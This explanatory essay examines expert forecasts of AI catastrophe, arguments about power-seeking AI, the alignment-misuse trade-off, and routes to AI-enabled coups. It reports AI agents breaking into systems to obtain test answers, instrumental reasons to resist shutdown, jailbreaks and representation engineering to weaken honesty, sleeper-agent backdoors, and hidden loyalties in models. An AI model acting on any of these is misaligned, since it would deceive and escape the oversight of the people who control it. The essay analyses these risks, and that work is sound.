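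Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that "could kill millions". This description is easy to misread because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also have counted, and the researchers did not ask for separate probabilities of death and financial loss.

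### Why the ranking is weak evidence

Small differences in the table mean very little. Weapons and cyberattacks scored three points higher than power centralisation, but if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the published intervals are compatible with anything from six points lower to 12 points higher. Their lead of about eight points over false information is more likely to be real. But the intervals only describe how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they don't account for errors that all the experts share.

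"Dangerous capabilities", the category with the highest figure, doesn't help us choose between malice and error. It covers abilities such as deception, designing weapons and breaking into computers, whether the harm comes through a malicious person, a misaligned system or an ordinary failure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it overlaps with the weapons and cyberattacks category, and that a case of someone using AI to make a biological weapon could belong in both. The experts who rated it didn't have to say which source of harm they had in mind. If they were all thinking of terrorists, the study would show much more concern about malice than if they were all thinking of runaway AI.

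The line between misalignment and error was just as unclear. One panel member imagined an AI system that can run laboratory experiments and, while trying to solve a human problem, creates a virus that leaks and kills everyone. The expert attributed this to the AI "pursuing its own 'goal'", the study's label for misalignment. If the system didn't know the virus was dangerous, the disaster would be an honest error under the definitions used here, like the accident at Sverdlovsk.

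Competitive dynamics are a different kind of risk. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls them "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. A company that releases an unsafe model to beat a rival might cause a disaster through misuse, misalignment or error, so it makes little sense to rank competitive pressure against the disasters it makes more likely.

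Experts also rated only the fields in which they claimed expertise, so each estimate comes from a different group. Eighty-four people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 125 in misalignment and 127 in lack of robustness. People tend to choose a field because they think it is important, and those who work on cyberattacks may find a catastrophic one easier to imagine. This could affect the estimates considerably. For example, only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and they gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 with pragmatic measures, the same as the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks.

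Another part of the survey provides a partial check on this problem, because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Disinformation and influence, another form of malicious use, was chosen by 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by 21.6%. This is better evidence that the panel as a whole worried about malice, but there was no consensus, since almost three-quarters of its members left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

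An average can also hide strong disagreement. If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the other 20 put it at 65%, the average is 21%, an estimate none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as misalignment. One panel member doubted that AI tools were advanced enough to form their own goals. Another expected models by 2030 to complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought that a misaligned model could well go undetected and attack critical infrastructure.

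All of them answered before the AI break-ins of July 2026, which might have raised their estimates for misalignment. The theft from Binance and the year's other intrusions might also have raised their estimates for malicious use, so it is hard to guess how the ranking would change.

The researchers also did not separate the risk that AI adds from the risk that already existed. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's (2026) forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk. If not, AI might have become associated with dangers without increasing them. This objection is strongest for wars and cyberattacks, which killed people and cost money long before AI. It is weaker for misalignment, which would pose no risk without AI. A ranking by added risk could therefore put misalignment higher than the published ranking does.

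Slattery told Burnham that the results were meant to show what experts think deserves attention now, not to predict that these things would happen. That is a reasonable use for them. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study, goes further and argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That conclusion depends on the probabilities being roughly right, but not on the order of the risks.

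### Other forecasts

The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, and past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of the panel also volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

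Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The highest of these is about a sixtieth of the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the gap could come from definitions, because the organisers of one such tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, not one million, and did not count financial losses. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. By that standard, a true figure of 2% would be consistent with the panel's 21%.

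A larger survey also suggests that researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI with the wrong goals. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how concerned they were about 11 scenarios over the next thirty years. They found that 86% had substantial or extreme concern about false information, such as deepfakes. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, the share was 73%, and it was the same for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful drew less concern than any of these.

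That survey measured concern rather than probability, and a person can reasonably worry more about a likely harm than about a worse but less likely one. It also predates AI agents that can work for hours without supervision. In 2023, researchers knew of many real disasters caused by people, but they had to imagine an AI system breaking into a company on its own initiative.

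## As AI grows more capable, are people or the systems the greater danger?

Surveys that stop at 2030 leave out a later stage, when AI systems may be better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some philosophers and computer scientists expect people to remain the main danger even then, because some people already want to hurt or dominate others. Others expect the systems to become the main danger, because nobody will be able to control them. Still others think that reducing one danger tends to increase the other.

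*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found that the opposing sides partly share a concern about what people will do with AI. They disagree about whether autonomous AI is also a danger.

### The case that people are the greater danger

Eight speakers in that study made the same basic argument, that AI systems are tools that people direct and have no will of their own. They said the harm comes from human decisions that AI enables or amplifies, such as decisions to manipulate or spy on people, so any danger to civilisation starts with human misuse.

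The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a related view in *I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords* (2025). He argues that some people already want to kill or rule others, whereas a machine would not necessarily acquire such a motive. Steven Pinker, who bet against Rees on bioterror, made a similar point in 2015. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, he wrote that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". On this view, intelligence and the desire to be in charge are separate traits that happen to occur together in some people.

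Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, answered a similar argument by saying that indifference is enough to make a machine dangerous. Builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest don't hate the ants. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system superior to people in virtually every cognitive ability, could likewise destroy people because they were in its way. This reply shows that "machines will not be dangerous" doesn't follow from "machines will not be hostile". It doesn't establish that people would be in the way, which takes a separate argument about what goals such a system would have.

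The premise that AI is only a tool has also become harder to defend, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone telling them to. Motherboard's *Superintelligence and fear mongering* contrasts a weapon, which needs a malicious or incompetent user to hurt anyone, with a superintelligence, which would itself be an agent.

A more careful version of the argument doesn't need that premise. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then spending a year at OpenAI, jokingly divides people who worry about AI into "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches. The Orthodox worry almost entirely about a misaligned agent that deceives people while it works to destroy them. Aaronson sides with the Reform branch, which accepts that this could happen but worries at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon, and expects that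 to threaten humanity's survival much sooner.

Aaronson also thinks intelligence can achieve only so much by itself. To threaten humanity's existence, even a misaligned agent would need a stable power source, reliable ways to affect the physical world and probably human allies, all of which a hostile government already has.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answered Aaronson point by point in the comments. He agreed that people would be able to destroy the world with AI before AI could do it alone, but guessed that the gap would be only about a year. He put the chance that people would do so in that year at around 5%, and thought the risk from misaligned AI was much higher. He also doubted that a clever system would struggle to find allies, since it could pretend to be harmless and then use persuasion or hacking. He suspected that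 this question might be their real point of disagreement.

This argument depends heavily on the length of the gap. If people have a 5% chance of destroying the world each year, the chance rises to about 40% over a ten-year gap. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's yearly figure and expects slow progress towards autonomous AI could therefore end up close to Aaronson's view.

Events since 2022 have not settled the question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no human accomplices, so AI can evidently do some damage without human help. But they were running on OpenAI's computers, which the company's staff could switch off, and the harm was tiny compared with what Aaronson and Kokotajlo were discussing.

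Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whose 2016 taxonomy supplied the incident databases' labels, argues that the worst case is an AI system that someone designs to be malevolent. Such a system can have all the faults of a well-meant one, including bugs and badly chosen goals, as well as a harmful purpose. Its designer will also have removed any safeguards that might have limited the damage.

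Accidents could be the larger risk overall, even though the worst case may well come from malice. Suppose 100 groups build extremely capable systems. One group is malicious, and each of the other 99 has a 5% chance of losing control of its system by accident. We should then expect about five accidental disasters for every deliberate one. The malicious group also has to solve the same technical problem as the others, because someone who wants an AI system to subdue a country has to get it to follow orders, just as someone who wants it to cure cancer does. Only someone content with indiscriminate destruction could do without control.

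### The case that the systems are the greater danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence using anything like today's methods. If nobody can control the system, the developer's intentions won't change the result.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace sets out the usual argument for existential risk from AI before criticising it. If people build superhuman AI, the systems will probably pursue goals. If they do, those goals will probably be bad from a human point of view, since nobody knows how to give a system the right goals and training may leave it with others. And if most of the systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control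 of it. They might do this quickly, for instance by improving themselves or inventing new technology, or slowly, by accumulating power.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the step about goals by comparing training to evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it gave their descendants a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Nobody looking at that selection pressure would have predicted artificial sweeteners. Similarly, developers who reward an AI system for helpful behaviour might produce one that pursues a goal loosely connected with helpfulness, and the difference might appear only when the system had new options.

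Instrumental convergence, an idea that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made influential, is the usual explanation of why a system with a bad goal would also try to take over. Some things are useful for almost any goal. A system whose goal is to design better batteries can do more with more computers and money. It can't design anything if people switch it off, and it will stop designing batteries if they give it another goal. It therefore has a reason to gather resources, avoid being switched off and keep its present goal, even if power isn't part of that goal.

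A simple count illustrates the mathematical versions of this argument. Suppose switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on keeps nine others possible. If the system's goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is better for nine goals out of ten. Turner and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result, that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions in a certain class of environments. But developers don't pick goals at random. They try to train systems to accept being switched off, and we can't estimate from the count how often they will fail.

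In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the argument against the two objections they consider strongest. One comes from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), who argues that an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more likely than some alternative would. Even if power is useful, then, seizing the whole world would have to help more than acquiring a moderate amount of power, and for many goals it would not. A system that keeps a firm's accounts needs a computer and access to the bank statements. Controlling the army would not help it, and trying to gain that control could lead people to shut the system down. A system may also do better by getting good at its particular task than by gathering general-purpose power.

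Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks of a takeover would be small for a system far superior to people, and the benefits would be large for any open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, where the system could always do more. They think developers have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. They also point out that using a more effective method doesn't rule out using a less effective one as well. Drinking water may be the most important thing a person does to stay alive, but people also see doctors. A system that can do many things at once could work directly on its task and also seek power.

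The reply is fairly convincing for open-ended goals, but it depends on takeover being easy. If it would not be easy, Sharadin's comparison of drawbacks and benefits could well favour restraint. The July 2026 break-ins fit either account, since OpenAI's agents seized control of machines but apparently only to get the answers to a test.

The other objection is that advanced AI will not be a coherent maximiser. Training might instead produce a bundle of competing habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. A dog that begs when it hears a plate has learned a habit that gets it food, but it is not planning how to get as much food as possible. Similarly, reward in reinforcement learning changes a system's tendencies without necessarily becoming the system's goal.

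Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system trained this way can still learn to plan, because planning is a very flexible way to earn reward. A system that can plan can work out that power is useful. Even a system that has only a collection of habits might have dangerous ones, since training keeps the habits that work. They add that people aren't coherent maximisers either, yet many would plausibly take control of the world if they could do it safely. This last reply also supports the view that people are the greater danger, since it assumes that many people would become tyrants if nothing stopped them.

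They add an analogy for readers who reject the whole theory of power-seeking. Suppose astronomers learned that superintelligent aliens able to enslave or destroy humanity were about to arrive, and that every theory about the aliens' intentions was flawed. The aliens might be friendly, but few people would find the situation acceptable. The analogy gives a good reason for caution about building a superintelligent system, but a weaker reason to think that the system would be more dangerous than the people who might otherwise control it.

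Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that the danger depends on how a system works. A system that runs on habits, or whose goals have a natural end, may be less inclined to extreme power-seeking. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Most arguments against this claim involve some part of the system taking over its behaviour for other ends, and the paper rejects them all as flawed. But developers now train their agents heavily by reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so the paper's conclusion, even if correct, may not apply to the systems people use. A perfect imitation of a malicious expert would also still be very useful to malicious people.

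Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue instead, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that nobody can test the theory. They write on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics have told it that its work will destroy the world. They also object that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for opponents to answer. One commenter replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence for an argument.

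The complaint is fair about the final step, because nobody can run an experiment on a system that doesn't exist. But researchers can test some of the earlier steps, such as whether systems acquire goals their developers didn't intend, try to disable oversight, or try to avoid being replaced. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite several experiments from 2024 in which language models did such things, though they warn that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what happens inside it.

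Grace also objects that the same reasoning seems to imply that companies would take over the world. A large company can do far more than any individual, and its goals differ from most people's, yet companies have not taken over. A defender of the argument can answer that companies are made of people, who can leave, leak or refuse, and that no company is as far ahead of its rivals as a superintelligence might be. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the conclusion depend on how large the difference in ability becomes.

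Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce the case that AI will destroy humanity to two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable those whose goals would lead them to do so. If each of these has a 50% chance of working, regardless of whether the others work, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is about 66%. None of these chances comes from data, so people who agree about the structure of the argument can still reach very different conclusions.

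### The case that the two dangers are linked

Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a superintelligence won't do what people want, whereas the Los Angeles Times opinion article *The real AI nightmare* warns that we should be more afraid of AI that will. A commenter on a forum for effective altruists had some sympathy with the article's view but disliked the idea that only one danger can be the "real" one. To guarantee that an AI system will be kind to animals, for instance, someone would have to be able to guarantee something about its behaviour in general.

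The philosopher Simon Friederich (2023) argues that if a completely aligned system is powerful enough to dominate humanity, so are its operators, because such a system by definition tries to do whatever they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung combine this point with the argument about power-seeking to get what they call the alignment dilemma. A superintelligence may take control if it doesn't obey, but if it obeys perfectly, it serves whoever commands it.

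They don't think the dilemma is strict. Much depends on whose goals the system is aligned with. A system that serves a company's owners can ignore everyone else's interests, while one that serves the interests of everyone who can be wronged has nobody left to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be reliable enough not to take over, yet not reliable enough to carry out a would-be dictator's long, complicated plan. A barely aligned system might also follow one catastrophic order and still escape control later.

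The risk also depends on whether alignment is static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals but doesn't adapt if those goals change, while a dynamically aligned system does. Dynamic alignment makes elaborate misuse easier, because a plan with many steps usually needs new orders along the way. Static alignment makes such a plan harder, but the system may become misaligned as its operators' goals change.

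For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a trade-off between the two dangers, whose size researchers have to discover. To illustrate the stakes with invented numbers, suppose that a superintelligence nobody controls has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that people who control one have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with it.

| Chance that the developers can control the system | Catastrophe from loss of control | Catastrophe from misuse | Total |
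|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 2% | 47% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| 90% | 5% | 18% | 23% |

Better control makes misuse nine times as likely in this example, but it cuts the total risk in half. Misuse overtakes loss of control as the greater danger once the chance of control exceeds about 71%. If the people in control instead had an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, raising the chance of control from 10% to 90% would increase the total risk from 53% to 77%. So whether alignment research makes the world safer depends on whether the people in control would be less dangerous than a system that nobody controls.

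Most people in the debate assume that superhuman AI would be better under human control than uncontrolled. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* points out that not everyone agrees. Brian Tomasik, who studies how to reduce future suffering, gives only a 52% chance that human-controlled superhuman AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. His estimate concerns suffering alone, and people who also care about humanity's survival have a further reason to prefer human control. Still, it is a reminder that the value of human control depends on who has it.

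The same question arose on a small scale in the United States recently, when Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, expects AI systems to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private sector within 20 years, and asks whom they will answer to. He objects to the government's threats against Anthropic, but thinks the government could reasonably have declined to buy from a company able to cut off its weapons. A model that refuses some orders may protect the public from a bad government, but it also gives whoever chose which orders it refuses a say in what the army does.

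### Which training methods make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because a criminal can't do much with a model that doesn't reliably follow instructions. They then examine the main methods developers use to make models follow instructions.

The most important methods train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. In constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback instead of people. Developers typically use these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

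Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including someone who wants to make a weapon. Harmlessness is supposed to compensate by making the model refuse harmful requests. But users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals, often by setting one of these aims against another, and people who can retrain the model can remove its harmlessness with a small amount of further training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without much training in helpfulness would be far less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless.

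Methods for making models safe can also be used to make them harmful. A developer who can train a model to refuse requests for malware can use the same procedure to train it to comply. When Anthropic's researchers introduced constitutional AI in 2022, they acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen it while the model is running. They can just as easily weaken it to make the model more deceptive. This gives very precise control, but only to people with access to the model's internals.

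Access largely determines who can misuse each method. Anyone who can prompt a model can try to get past its refusals. Learning from feedback requires the ability to retrain the model, which some companies sell to their customers. Representation engineering normally requires the weights, so only the developer can use it unless somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Every user of an open-weight model can use the same methods as its developer.

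Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by developers as the most straightforward danger, since developers have the skill and the access, and a government or an owner could pressure them. Some safety goals could increase this danger. Corrigibility, for example, means that a system lets people correct it. This makes the system less likely to resist being switched off or retrained, but if it accepts any correction, it will also accept malicious ones.

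If training gave a superintelligent agent the goal of resisting misuse, the agent would probably succeed. However, customers rarely want an assistant that resists their instructions, and the training might only partly work. The result could be a system that is useful to criminals and resists misuse too weakly to stop them. A system that resisted retraining would also be harder to correct if its goals turned out to be wrong.

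Other approaches may avoid the trade-off. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. It makes refusals harder to bypass and gives nobody a new way to steer the model, although a robust system with a bad goal would be harder to redirect. AI control methods, such as monitoring a system on the assumption that it may be misaligned, limit what it can do without making it more obedient. Developers could also favour goals with a clear end, or systems that follow simple habits and plan little, though either choice would make the systems somewhat less useful.

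Laws and institutions look more promising still, because they often reduce both dangers. Companies or countries that race each other have less time to check for misalignment and misuse. Independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, and rules that make sellers of computing power identify their customers could each help with one danger without obviously increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It gives more people a chance to misuse the model, but it also lets independent researchers study it and keeps powerful AI from belonging to only a few.

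The evidence for a trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse is strongest for helpfulness training, where the same ability plainly serves good and bad users. There is much weaker evidence that alignment research as a whole makes a catastrophe through misuse more likely, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call that part of their argument speculative. They examined only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly. They don't conclude that researchers should abandon alignment, since a method that increases the risk of misuse may reduce the risk of misalignment by more.

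### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would spend less effort deciding which danger is greater. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. In many fields where mistakes are dangerous, people still use simple statistical models decades after better ones appeared, partly because complicated models fail in unexpected ways. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

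"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. The paper argues that defending humanity against a superintelligence would mean putting AI under central control, whereas defending against people who use AI for their own ends means preventing power from becoming concentrated, often by making AI more widely available. Part of its case for resilience is that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, central control would increase the risk from such people.

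They also think the best defences against misuse usually lie outside the model. A language model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. Society already has many protections against hackers and terrorists, and can strengthen them against attacks that use AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects most of the assumptions behind this view. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that control without alignment would be enough. If a superintelligence arrives within a few years, society won't have had decades to adapt.

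Slow adoption is also more reassuring about errors than about malice. A hospital waits for trials and approval before it relies on a new tool, which limits how much harm a faulty one can do. Criminals don't need approval, and both the intruders who attacked Mexican government agencies and the group that had AI agents rebuild its malware were using recent models almost as soon as they came out.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change, but doubts that the labour market is the right test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. This is a hard case for resilience. A company can send a software patch to a million computers overnight, whereas people have to make, ship and inject a vaccine while the disease spreads.

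Kapoor and Narayanan, from one camp, and several members of the AI Futures Project, from the other, set out where they agree in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will work much like a normal technology unless and until much stronger systems arrive, and that it will still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. They also wanted many of the same policies in the meantime.

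In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence. The argument for resilience now depends less on slow technical progress, but it still requires institutions to adapt at least as fast as the threats do.

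### What the dispute turns on

The answer depends most on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. A taxonomy of expert views co-written by Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, includes a "dominance doctrine" and an "extinction doctrine". Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first group with sufficiently advanced AI to be able to overcome every opponent easily, while believers in the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of the AI. Both groups expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, but they disagree about whether people will be able to control it.

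Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who could steer a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but he questioned whether it makes sense to speak of controlling one. Tests of present systems can't settle that question. In OpenAI's experiment after the July break-ins, ordinary product safeguards made attacks much rarer, but only among agents that people could still detect and switch off.

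If control is possible, the number of groups that have it becomes important. Suppose each group that controls a catastrophically powerful system has a 1% chance of misusing it each year. With five such groups, the annual chance that at least one does so is about 5%. With 500, it is more than 99%. On these figures, having few groups would be far safer. But the calculation assumes that each group could do the same damage regardless of what the others did. A group with 499 equally powerful rivals may not be able to conquer anyone, because the rivals can resist. It could still release a virus, and the rivals may only be able to retaliate afterwards. The number of groups therefore affects the risk of domination differently from the risk of mass destruction.

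The answer also depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. When defenders get a new capability first, they may be able to repair the weaknesses it exposes. Suppose a model finds flaws in hospital software and attackers get a similar model six months later. Hospitals that need three months to install repairs will be ready in time, but those that need a year will be exposed for six months, and better models may find more flaws before those hospitals finish.

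Many of these defences work against both people and AI systems. Repairing a security flaw stops both a human thief and a misaligned agent from exploiting it, and a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA can refuse one from either. Someone who is unsure which danger is greater can therefore still support much of this work. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could find an attack that no defender had thought of. If they are right, resilience would help against the weaker systems that come first but would fail against a superintelligence, where it matters most.

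## Could the people who control AI use it to seize power?

Presidents, generals, heads of AI companies and the engineers who train models already have access that an outside criminal would need to steal. Using AI to take power that nobody had given them would be treachery. Until now, taking and holding power has required many helpers, including soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them could refuse.

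In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers across Germany went on strike. Kapp gave up within five days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote against it less than three hours later. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office and observed that the lawmakers could act so quickly partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

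A rough calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes the plot is about one in 23,000. If AI does the work of all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90%. Real people influence each other, and many will obey a lawful president, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a plotter who needs fewer people still has fewer chances of meeting one who refuses.

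AI systems can refuse too, as Claude did when a propagandist wanted to name innocent people as militants. However, a thousand copies of one model are likely to respond to an order in much the same way, so whoever trains the model can decide for all of them at once whether they refuse. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

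### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. The group could make AI systems loyal to whoever heads an institution, build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the strongest models for itself.

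Ordinary purchasing decisions could leave a government with AI systems that are openly loyal to an office-holder. Suppose a government buys AI agents to sort intelligence, plan army logistics and fly drones. The contract requires them to follow the chain of command, which is headed by the president, but doesn't specify what they should do if an order is illegal. Over the next decade, officers and officials retire and the government doesn't replace them. Then a president loses an election, declares an emergency and orders the systems to keep control of the capital. A court rules against the president, but the systems keep obeying the president because they take orders only from the chain of command.

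The easiest time to stop this would be before the government signs the contract. Lawmakers, military lawyers or the supplier could insist that the systems obey the law and the courts as well as the president. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance happened at roughly this stage. By the time of the emergency, the only people still able to intervene might be the few technicians who still maintain the drones.

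An AI system with a hidden loyalty is hard to detect because it behaves normally until it has a chance to help whoever it secretly serves. Developers can already train simpler versions of this behavior. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

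Serving a person is much harder than reacting to a date, though. A loyal system would have to recognise what would help its master in situations nobody had planned for, and hide its loyalty from testers. There is no public evidence that anyone has built one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry partly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on long after the person who instilled it had stopped changing the training data.

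Suppose an AI company's chief executive and two engineers secretly add such a loyalty to a model. The company tests the model for dangerous answers and finds none. The model helps train the next one, which the company sells to the army, the police and most ministries. During a constitutional crisis some years later, those systems delay messages to the chief executive's opponents and give their advisers bad information.

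Someone could stop this plot before the sale if a colleague noticed an unexplained change to the training data or outside inspectors had access to the full training records. Stopping it after the sale would be much harder, because officials who suspected something would probably use AI to investigate, and those systems might have the same loyalty.

Exclusive access to a model could help a few people seize power without any tampering. A company might develop a model that can do most of its research, and delay the release because criminals could misuse it. Only the chief executive, a small team and a few security officials can use the model, and outsiders still think the company's best model is the one on sale. The people with access use it first to improve the company's products, then for advice on negotiations with the government, and eventually to plan how to make the government dependent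 on them.

The board, the staff or the government could intervene, but only if they learned how strong the model was and what its users were asking it to do while they could still switch it off. A delay in releasing the model might begin for good reasons, since withholding a dangerous model protects the public from criminals. But the delay also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else, and an insider with bad intentions could give the same explanation for it.

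### What the leaders of AI companies have said

The people who could carry out such plans have warned about them publicly. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei argued that the need for people to carry out their orders has limited autocrats, and that AI could remove this limit. After discussing governments, he called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These companies control large data centres, know best how to use the strongest models and may influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. Amodei suggested that a company could use its products to brainwash its users.

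In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's essay expresses most worry about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then other autocracies, and then AI companies. He calls this order "curious". Anthropic does have an interest in persuading people that others are more dangerous. But in his later essay, Amodei put companies and governments on a more equal footing and doubted that anyone could safely entrust such capable AI entirely to either.

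Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council on September 23, 2026 that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. According to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026), he also warned that people who see themselves as AI's only trustworthy stewards could use that belief "to justify almost anything else". The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that he wanted democratic governments, not just laboratories in San Francisco, to shape the most important decisions.

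The temptation Altman warned about is real for people who think they are preventing something worse. OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they feared the wrong person might control advanced AI. In a 2017 email that became public during a lawsuit, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that the structure Musk wanted for the company could give Musk absolute control over such a system. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio rejected another common justification at the same Security Council meeting where Altman spoke, saying that the companies had chosen to race each other and that governments should not accept their claim to be trapped.

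These statements show that people with inside knowledge take the danger seriously. They give little idea of how likely it is, and they don't show that the speakers would restrain themselves, since a leader who wanted to seize power would have good reason to say the same things.

### Losing power without a coup

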